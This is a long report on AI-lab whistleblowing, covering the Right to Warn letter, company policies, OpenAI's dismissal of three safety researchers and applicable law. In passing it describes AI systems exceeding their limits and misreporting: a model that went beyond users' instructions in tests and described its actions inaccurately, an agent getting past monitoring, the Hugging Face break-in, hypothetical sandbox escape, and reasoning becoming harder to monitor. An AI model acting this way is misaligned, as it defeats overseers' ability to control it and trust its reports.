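Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

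The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, but have only weak duties to share this knowledge and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people able to hold them to account. Yet broad confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be failing to deal with them, and ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts.

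They asked companies to adopt four principles:

1. Do not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money or shares that people have earned.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

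OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", while Google DeepMind made no public comment, TIME reported.

### What the companies adopted

Most of what outsiders know about the companies' policies comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI described theirs in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (November 2025). That document has no answers from Meta, so Meta's entries below are based on its published code of conduct, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The table covers the first, second and fourth principles.

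| Company | No ban on criticism | Anonymous reporting | Going outside as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped standard non-disparagement terms in May 2024; keeps some mutual agreements | In a policy published in October 2024 and expanded by January 2026 | "Full" protection claimed in November 2025, citing only disclosures to government agencies |
| Anthropic | Promised in October 2024 that such terms would not stop people raising safety concerns | Yes, by November 2025 | "Full" protection claimed in November 2025 |
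| Google DeepMind | No clear public promise | Yes, by November 2025 | "Full" protection claimed in November 2025 |
| Meta | No clear public promise | An "integrity line" and a no-retaliation rule by November 2025; full policy unpublished | No clear public promise |
| xAI | Said in July 2025 that it had no such clauses | Not in July 2025; yes by November 2025 | Only for reports to a regulator, as of November 2025 |

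The companies have moved furthest on anonymous reporting. OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, and later expanded it from three pages to 13, with a separate category for AI safety concerns. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff who want to raise concerns, judged the new version the most comprehensive in the industry. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but had not made clear whether its promises against retaliation were legally binding. By then, Anthropic had published a narrower policy on breaches of its own safety framework.

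The signatories had asked for anonymity that staff could verify, which is harder to provide. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison of six developers, rated none of them as open about the outcomes of staff reports. Without that information, an employee can't tell whether earlier reports led to anything.

A company's openness to public criticism is easier to judge from what its staff do than from its policies. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks criticised the race to build superintelligence while working at Anthropic, and hundreds of OpenAI and Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. In 2023, an OpenAI employee who spoke that freely after leaving would have risked their equity. But both companies endorsed the July statement, so signing it was a mild test of their tolerance compared with accusing a named executive of breaking a safety rule.

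The last principle is still the furthest from adoption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the survey answer that promised broad protection for staff who go to outsiders when internal channels fail. The question gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples. But OpenAI also said in the survey that its confidentiality clauses "could impact some forms of public disclosure". An employee could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would protect them if they reported a concern to a government agency, but might not if they gave an interview to a newspaper.

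The survey answers deserve some caution. In the Future of Life Institute's July survey (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025), xAI listed five kinds of retaliation that its policy explicitly banned, including dismissal and blacklisting. In November, it answered that the policy banned none of the listed kinds. The policy may have changed, or a different person may have filled in the form. Outsiders can't tell because xAI keeps the policy private.

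The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average score of 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy easy to find and read, while Google scored 2 and Anthropic 0. Google and Anthropic therefore earned much of their overall scores for protections that outsiders could not read in full.

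### Which secrets deserve protection?

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information private. A rival could copy an unpublished training method. Criminals could use the details of how an AI agent got past a company's monitoring, especially before engineers have fixed the weakness. Staff also need to be able to discuss half-formed worries with one another without expecting them to be published.

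OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which protects some whistleblowers, in September 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes.

The need for secrecy can justify a confidentiality agreement, but not a ban on criticism. Someone can say that a company released a model too early without revealing how the model works, and if they do reveal it, the confidentiality agreement already applies. A non-disparagement agreement only adds protection against embarrassment. Companies may fairly pay for that protection in an ordinary employment dispute, but doing so is much harder to defend when the embarrassing subject is a danger to the public.

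Some information is both a legitimate secret and the best evidence of a safety problem. Figures for the computing power that Jan Leike's team received would have shown whether OpenAI was keeping its 20% promise, but they could also have helped competitors estimate its plans. The Right to Warn signatories dealt with such cases by asking staff to try confidential routes first and to reveal no more than necessary. Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Without that deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

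### Money, visas and colleagues

Even if every company abolished its non-disparagement agreements, many employees would still have a lot to lose. Employees who resign normally lose any shares that have not yet vested. According to Axios, Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares this way, because staff there must stay six months before any vest. Longer-serving staff face the same problem repeatedly, because more shares are usually due to vest in a few months. OpenAI eased this pressure in December 2025 by ending a vesting restriction on new hires, though Fortune (2025) linked the change to competition for talent.

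Vested shares can also give people a financial stake in a company they have left. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued. He was evidently willing to say so in public, but someone more cautious might wait until they had sold their shares.

Speaking in public may be riskier for foreign staff, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. In the US, an H-1B visa depends on an employer's sponsorship, and a worker generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A visa holder who resigns on principle may not have as long to look for work as a citizen with savings, and may have to move a family abroad.

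The field is also small, so a researcher who leaves one frontier developer may soon want a job at another, or a recommendation from a former manager. An insider quoted in AIWI's 2025 appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". For example, a manager might leave someone off an interesting project without giving a reason. Some people seem to fear attention even when their bosses agree with them. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, although leaders of their companies had signed too.

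Other employees keep quiet because they think it is the responsible choice. A safety researcher who embarrasses the company may lose access to unreleased models, or managers may stop consulting the whole team. If the researcher's work reduces the danger, silence may do more good than a public warning. But the researcher can use the same reasoning to justify staying and keeping quiet at every new launch, and no change to the law would remove the dilemma.

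### Asking the people who stay quiet

Nobody has good figures on how many insiders hold back or why. AIWI is running an anonymous survey to find out, which it developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division can take part. AIWI asks what concerns people could raise, what would stop them and which channels they know about. It has not yet published a sample size or any results.

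The survey will reach some people who would never sign an open letter, but people who trust AIWI or have a grievance may be more likely to answer. To check that respondents work at these companies without asking who they are, AIWI includes questions about details that only insiders should know and looks for inconsistent answers. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not rank companies, so the results may not show where people feel least free to speak.

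After AIWI campaigned for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* AIWI has not named the company publicly. A small mistake in AIWI's own survey could also put off staff who worry about being identified, the people it most needs to hear from. The introduction promises "no metadata collection", but the answers to common questions say that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the form.

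## Are staff punished for raising safety concerns?

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The three suspect they were dismissed for raising safety concerns, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly right, which makes it hard to establish retaliation, meaning dismissal, loss of pay or other harm an employer imposes on someone for raising a concern.

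### What would prove retaliation?

An employer that wants to get rid of a critic has a strong incentive to hide that motive. It will usually give another reason, which may well be true, because most people who work somewhere for years break a rule at some point. The employer also owns the emails and investigators' notes that would show the managers' motives, and it may have a good reason to keep them private, such as sparing the dismissed person embarrassment.

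Proving that an employee was punished for raising a safety concern means showing that the employee raised it, that managers knew about it, and that it helped cause the punishment. The last of these is usually the hardest to prove, and statutes differ on how large a role the concern must have played.

A message in which a manager says an employee was punished for raising a safety concern would be close to proof of retaliation. Without one, the best evidence is often a comparison with how the company treated other staff who did the same thing. Suppose ten employees use an unapproved messaging app, and the company warns nine of them and dismisses the tenth, who had criticised its safety tests. The company would still have to explain why it punished the tenth more harshly for the same offence. If it had dismissed all ten, the claim of retaliation would be weak.

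A dismissal soon after a complaint can also suggest retaliation, as can a change in the company's explanation or a departure from its usual procedure. None of these is conclusive. Timing, for example, is weak evidence when someone complains every week, because a dismissal at any time would come soon after a complaint.

### The three researchers

All three had worked on a 2025 paper about reading AI models' "chain of thought", along with co-authors who included leaders from several frontier developers. Many models now write out their reasoning as text before they answer, and people or software can check that text for signs of bad behaviour. The paper warned that this check could be lost, for example if a developer built a model that did more of its thinking internally, where nobody can read it.

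At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why the reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor. Balesni, a founding member of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, tested models for misbehaviour and worked on an agreement between companies to keep reasoning readable. He also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, then co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter the three wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies, says she also coined the term "pacing" that the July statement made popular.

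### The search for a leak

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from late October reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

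Greenblatt was also working on the Hugging Face investigation because METR had hired him to help read the agents' logs. Korbak said the two communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt of the leak. Investigators also found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

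Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The three deny being its source and say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

### What each of them was told

When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A week later, each of them gave a somewhat different reason for their firing.

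Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the reason he was given, without details or anything in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he objected that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. He later told the Journal that OpenAI had complained of "unsanctioned channels". OpenAI's two explanations are consistent if it was objecting to his Signal chats with Greenblatt, who was working for METR at the time.

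Balesni said that in his exit call, OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News quotes him as saying that OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, but the department never did. Her phone combined the two inboxes, and in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. By her account, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company did not object to the access itself, but she did not say what it did object to.

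### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers published their letter on 8 October. It runs to four pages, and they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which share responsibility for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They made three recommendations:

1. Keep the promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and do not use the dismissals as an excuse to end or narrow that work.
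2. Preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and do not go ahead with developments that weaken it further while safety depends on it.
3. Support open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and outsiders, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

They also wrote that colleagues were spreading rumours about them, including one about a shared board-level memo that OpenAI had never raised with them.

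OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries in full. They wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the firings were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out. They promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes, agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable, and said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors. They gave no further details because they preferred to keep employment matters private and thought a public exchange would resolve nothing.

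OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told Fortune of a "pattern of misconduct". An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

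Privacy is a fair reason for OpenAI not to publish the details, but a poor reason to withhold them from the three people concerned. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to all three directly with any specific concerns. Weeks later, the three said they had still received no written explanation of what they had mishandled.

### What is agreed and what is not

| Subject | Common ground | In dispute |
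|---|---|---|
| The investigation | OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about model design | Whether any of the three had a part in it |
| Outside contacts | Korbak and Balesni talked to Greenblatt, partly on Signal | Whether they shared confidential information or went beyond their jobs |
| Disappearing messages | Some of the three used them | Whether this was concealment or, as Korbak says, basic security practice |
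| The executive's email | Wang had access and opened a sensitive message | Whether she did anything worse than make a mistake |
| The decision | OpenAI had lost trust in all three | Whether their safety concerns influenced it |

OpenAI's account has some support. A news story prompted the investigation, so the company had a reason to investigate other than the researchers' opinions. A company can also legitimately keep its model designs secret. Anthropic gave METR much broader access in October but still told its staff not to share model architectures with METR. Self-deleting messages to a suspected leaker give an investigator good reason to be concerned, although many people use that setting routinely. Deletion also destroys evidence that could have cleared the sender.

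The researchers can point out that OpenAI has published no evidence that any of them leaked anything. It also dismissed Wang at the same time as the other two, although what it had told her was about an inbox, not an outside contact. All three were known inside the company for arguing that OpenAI should make its models easier to monitor or that it should slow down. That gives OpenAI a possible motive, but hundreds of its other employees had also publicly called for the means to slow down.

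Balesni himself raised a third possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" after a difficult summer. In that case, OpenAI would have dismissed people who had done nothing seriously wrong, but not in retaliation for their views. The dismissals might still frighten colleagues as much as retaliation would.

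The best test would be to find out what happened to the others the security team questioned. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference in treatment.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it merited dismissal. They expressed concern that the company had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). In defending the researchers this way, the Democrats conceded more than the three themselves, who say they shared nothing they shouldn't have. If the researchers are right, they never blew the whistle to Greenblatt, and any retaliation was for what they had argued inside OpenAI.

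That difference may also matter legally. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, reserved judgement on the dismissals, but knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

### Why outside evaluators should care

An outside evaluator depends on a company's staff to explain what it is looking at. METR could read the agents' logs, but somebody at OpenAI had to tell it how the company had set up its systems and which records were worth requesting. Korbak did part of that job, and he also argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Both aims were reasonable, and a company that lets evaluators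 in has to balance them.

According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still writing the rules while the investigation was under way. If an employee has to guess at the rules and a wrong guess can end a career, the safest course is to answer only what the evaluator asks. The evaluator would then get accurate answers but could still miss the main problem because nobody suggested where to look.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026) points out that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after signing a White House accord that included a promise of outside evaluation. Koch and two co-authors, who between them have worked at a frontier developer and helped AI whistleblowers, saw a company promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. Their argument has a gap, because a company can agree to share information through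 channels it controls without letting each employee decide what to share, though it then needs to tell employees what those channels are.

The researchers' worst fear about METR did not come true. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, though on narrower terms than Sam Altman had promised. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of those terms lets Apollo Research, another of the four, publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who knows where the proof is can therefore be more useful to Apollo than one who only describes the problem.

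Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but better evidence would be hard to collect because frightened employees are unlikely to give their names. Without conceding anything about the dismissals, OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing a list of approved contacts and tools, naming the subjects that are off limits, and appointing someone to answer questions the same day.

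### Earlier disputes

Google had two similar disputes with the leaders of its Ethical AI team. In late 2020, it asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

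Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work and had arrived too late for proper review. Google also cited an email Gebru had sent to an internal group criticising the company's treatment of women and minority staff, which it called inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Employers seldom cite a complaint in writing as a reason for ending someone's job, so in this respect the evidence of retaliation is unusually direct. But the email was mainly about diversity and how managers had treated her, not about the dangers of language models.

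Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, defended her publicly. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its systems, and in February it dismissed her, saying she had copied confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly used a program to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about inequality and Gebru's dismissal. Collecting evidence of mistreatment can look the same as taking documents for other reasons, and it can break the same rule.

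OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked there before moving to reasoning research. Little is publicly known about Izmailov's case.

In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and shared it with board members. OpenAI's official reason for firing him was a different document, about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to outside researchers for comments. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his defence that this was a harmless brainstorming document and that only three people received it. In an account quoted in thezvi's post *OpenAI #8*,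 he says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner remembers the conversation correctly, OpenAI had a real complaint about the shared document but punished him more severely because he had raised a concern. That would be close to the proof of retaliation that is usually missing. But his account is the only public evidence of what was said.

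Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. According to *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026), OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a period of leave, because a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

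Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March after staff and investors objected. That makes Beiermeister's objection look sensible, but it doesn't show whether she discriminated against a colleague. Other employees were also arguing against the product, so her opinion alone did not set her apart.

### Is there a pattern?

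In six of these eight cases, all except Gebru's and Beiermeister's, the employer accused someone of mishandling information. Leaking may be a convenient charge to bring against a critic, because the company can refuse to give details by saying they are secret. But safety researchers also talk to outsiders more than most of their colleagues do, since many of the people who can check their work are at nonprofits and universities, so a company that enforced its secrecy rules evenly might still dismiss a lot of them.

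Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". But most of the company's known critics left by choice. Of eight safety-minded people who had recently left as of May 2024, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed only Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

Other critics spoke publicly while still employed, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic. At OpenAI, Josh Achiam objected in October 2025 to the company's use of subpoenas against nonprofit groups that had criticised it, and wrote that he might be risking his career. His move to chief futurist four months later could have been a promotion or a polite way to sideline him. Wang was one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but if signing alone had put people's jobs at risk, many more of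 them would probably have faced consequences by now.

OpenAI was also acting on some safety concerns at the time. The model it cancelled days before the dismissals had gone beyond users' instructions in tests and described its actions inaccurately, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). In other cases it seems to have overruled people. The House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. Ignoring a warning is a separate failing from punishing the person who gave it, though it may do more harm.

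The public cases suggest that staff at OpenAI can usually criticise the company's direction and keep their jobs. The risk seems greater for people who discuss their work with outside researchers, but it is unclear whether OpenAI is punishing their views or only protecting its secrets. To find out, an investigator would need a list of everyone the company has investigated for mishandling information, including people who never worked on safety. The list would have to show what each person did and how they were punished. OpenAI could show it to an outside lawyer in confidence, or a court could order the company to disclose it.

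## Which channels can a worried employee use, and whom does the law protect?

An employee worried about safety at an AI company can tell a manager, use an internal hotline, write to the board, report to a regulator or legislator, ask a support organisation for help, or talk to a journalist. American law protects some of these reports, but often only if the employee believes the company has broken a law. It rarely protects a private-sector employee who goes to the press.

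Suppose an engineer in San Francisco believes that a model could escape its test environment and get into other companies' systems. The model hasn't done so yet, and she knows of no law her employer has broken. Someone at OpenAI could have been in this position before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### Inside the company

A worried employee can usually reach her manager fastest, and the manager may be able to stop the test the same day. But she can't raise a concern this way anonymously, and the manager may have set the deadline. OpenAI's executives reportedly put speed first when two employees warned them about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

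An employee can report to a hotline without giving her name, but the details of her report can still identify her. If only four people know how a test environment works, the company will suspect those four when someone reports its weaknesses.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give their safety staff a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. These rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a concern, but the company still decides whether to act on it, and a risky test may be over long before the directors learn of a report about it.

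Company policies differ in which concerns they cover. The engineer's worry would fit the AI safety category in OpenAI's policy even if nobody had broken a rule. Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of the company's own safety framework, so she would need to find a promise in the framework that it was failing to keep, perhaps one about securing models during tests. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind have not published their full policies, so a lawyer may have to ask a client there for an internal document before giving any advice.

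If her managers do nothing, the engineer can write to a director or to the company's safety committee. Neither has to reply to her or tell anyone else, except in the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires.

### Regulators and legislators

A regulator may be able to demand documents, which a worried employee can't do. But the United States has no single regulator for frontier AI, so the engineer would have to choose among authorities with partial powers. California's attorney general enforces SB 53. The SEC accepts anonymous tips and pays rewards, but its job is to protect investors. It might take an interest if a company had told investors its tests were securely isolated and she knew they weren't.

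The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may also protect staff of listed companies who report securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. Employees of Google and Meta already qualify, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic would too once their companies went public.

A whistleblower may never learn what a regulator did with a report. The SEC complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements has had no public result since 2024. California will be slightly more open from 2027, when its attorney general must start publishing a yearly, anonymised summary of the reports that safety staff make under SB 53. This should give the first official count of how often they use this route.

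Members of Congress can take a report from anyone and question the company in public, but an individual member can't compel an answer. Koch and his co-authors cite a member of Congress who complained that OpenAI was refusing to tell lawmakers about other incidents when they asked. The majority party controls the committees, which can issue subpoenas. The 20 House Democrats who questioned OpenAI about its dismissed researchers in October 2026 were in the minority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their party won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January 2027, a Democrat who receives a tip about an AI company will have a much better chance of getting the documents to check it.

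A congressional office may agree to keep a source's name confidential, but a very specific question in a public letter can still reveal the source to the company.

### Support organisations and the press

Support organisations such as AIWI can help an employee decide what to do, but they have no power to investigate a company. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes AIWI's services. AIWI puts people in touch with specialised lawyers, often free of charge, and offers grants towards their legal defence. Through its Third Opinion service, an employee can anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether specialists would normally trust a certain type of test environment, without naming her employer or describing the model.

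Psst.org, another nonprofit, runs an encrypted online "safe" where workers can leave information. Its lawyers look for people who have left similar information, so that nobody has to come forward alone. This could help a dozen people who have each noticed a small problem, but it's of little use in an emergency if nobody else has written in.

The law may not protect what employees tell such groups, although a conversation with their own lawyer is confidential. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The engineer does not suspect a breach, so she could not count on this immunity if she handed over details of the model.

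A journalist can publish a story within days, and regulators, investors and competitors will read it. Most journalists will promise a source anonymity, and many states let them refuse to name sources in court. The company can still search its records and question its staff, as OpenAI did after The Information's report about its Astra models. Nobody has to act on the story, and the company may dismiss and sue the engineer if she has revealed confidential details.

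### California, New York and Illinois

American whistleblower protections go back decades, but some work much better than others (Ganz and Koch, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, 2026). Congress has tended to pass them one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists a 1978 law for nuclear energy and later ones for federal employees and airlines. AI has no such law yet, so its workers' protection depends heavily on the state they work in.

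SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as those who test models for dangerous abilities. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, probably would not have qualified, and neither would a contractor. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the law a step in the right direction but prefers the proposed federal act, partly because it would cover more people.

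SB 53 also sets a high bar for the danger an employee reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The injuries must be serious, and the harm must come from a single incident. The statute lists which kinds of incident count, including a model evading its developer's control and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

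The engineer's concern is therefore the kind the law covers, but the potential harm may be too small. A model that broke into another company and read some files would do real harm, but probably far less than $1 billion. To qualify for protection, she would need grounds for thinking that this model could do far worse, such as other tests showing that it could shut down hospital systems. SB 53 would then protect her if she told a manager, a colleague with the power to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and her employer could not use a contract to stop her. She would still have no protection if she went to the press.

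California's general whistleblower law covers a much wider range of workers, but it requires a suspected breach of law, so it wouldn't help her.

She would be better off in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is older than its frontier AI law, applies to every industry. It protects current and former employees, and many individual contractors, who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if they can't identify a breach of law. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious or a supervisor already knows about the practice and won't correct it. Threatening to report a worker to the immigration authorities also counts as retaliation.

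Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois is also an exception. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has covered employees who tell a supervisor, a director or a government agency about a practice they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety.

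OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. Many of the people best placed to notice a danger therefore work in a state that protects them less than New York or Illinois would.

### Europe

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and within three months tell the person who made it what they are doing about it. Staff can also go directly to an authority.

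Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office afterwards. Gitau and colleagues describe the tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. One of them, AIWI's founder Karl Koch, advised the office as it developed the tool.

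European law still protects only reports about breaches, but these include reasonable suspicions that a breach is very likely to happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure. The engineer could argue that a weak test environment violates those duties or soon will. Her argument would be weaker if the company had not yet put the model on the European market, because it is often unclear how far the rules cover models used only in-house.

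The directive also protects people who go public if they have reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but she would probably struggle to use European law against a Californian employer that dismissed her. The EU whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so staff in Dublin or Paris have a much stronger claim to its protection.

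Many of Google DeepMind's researchers are in London, where British law protects workers who report concerns when they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if the danger is not illegal. The law covers disclosures to the press only under strict conditions.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would bar employers from punishing current or former employees or independent contractors for reporting a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

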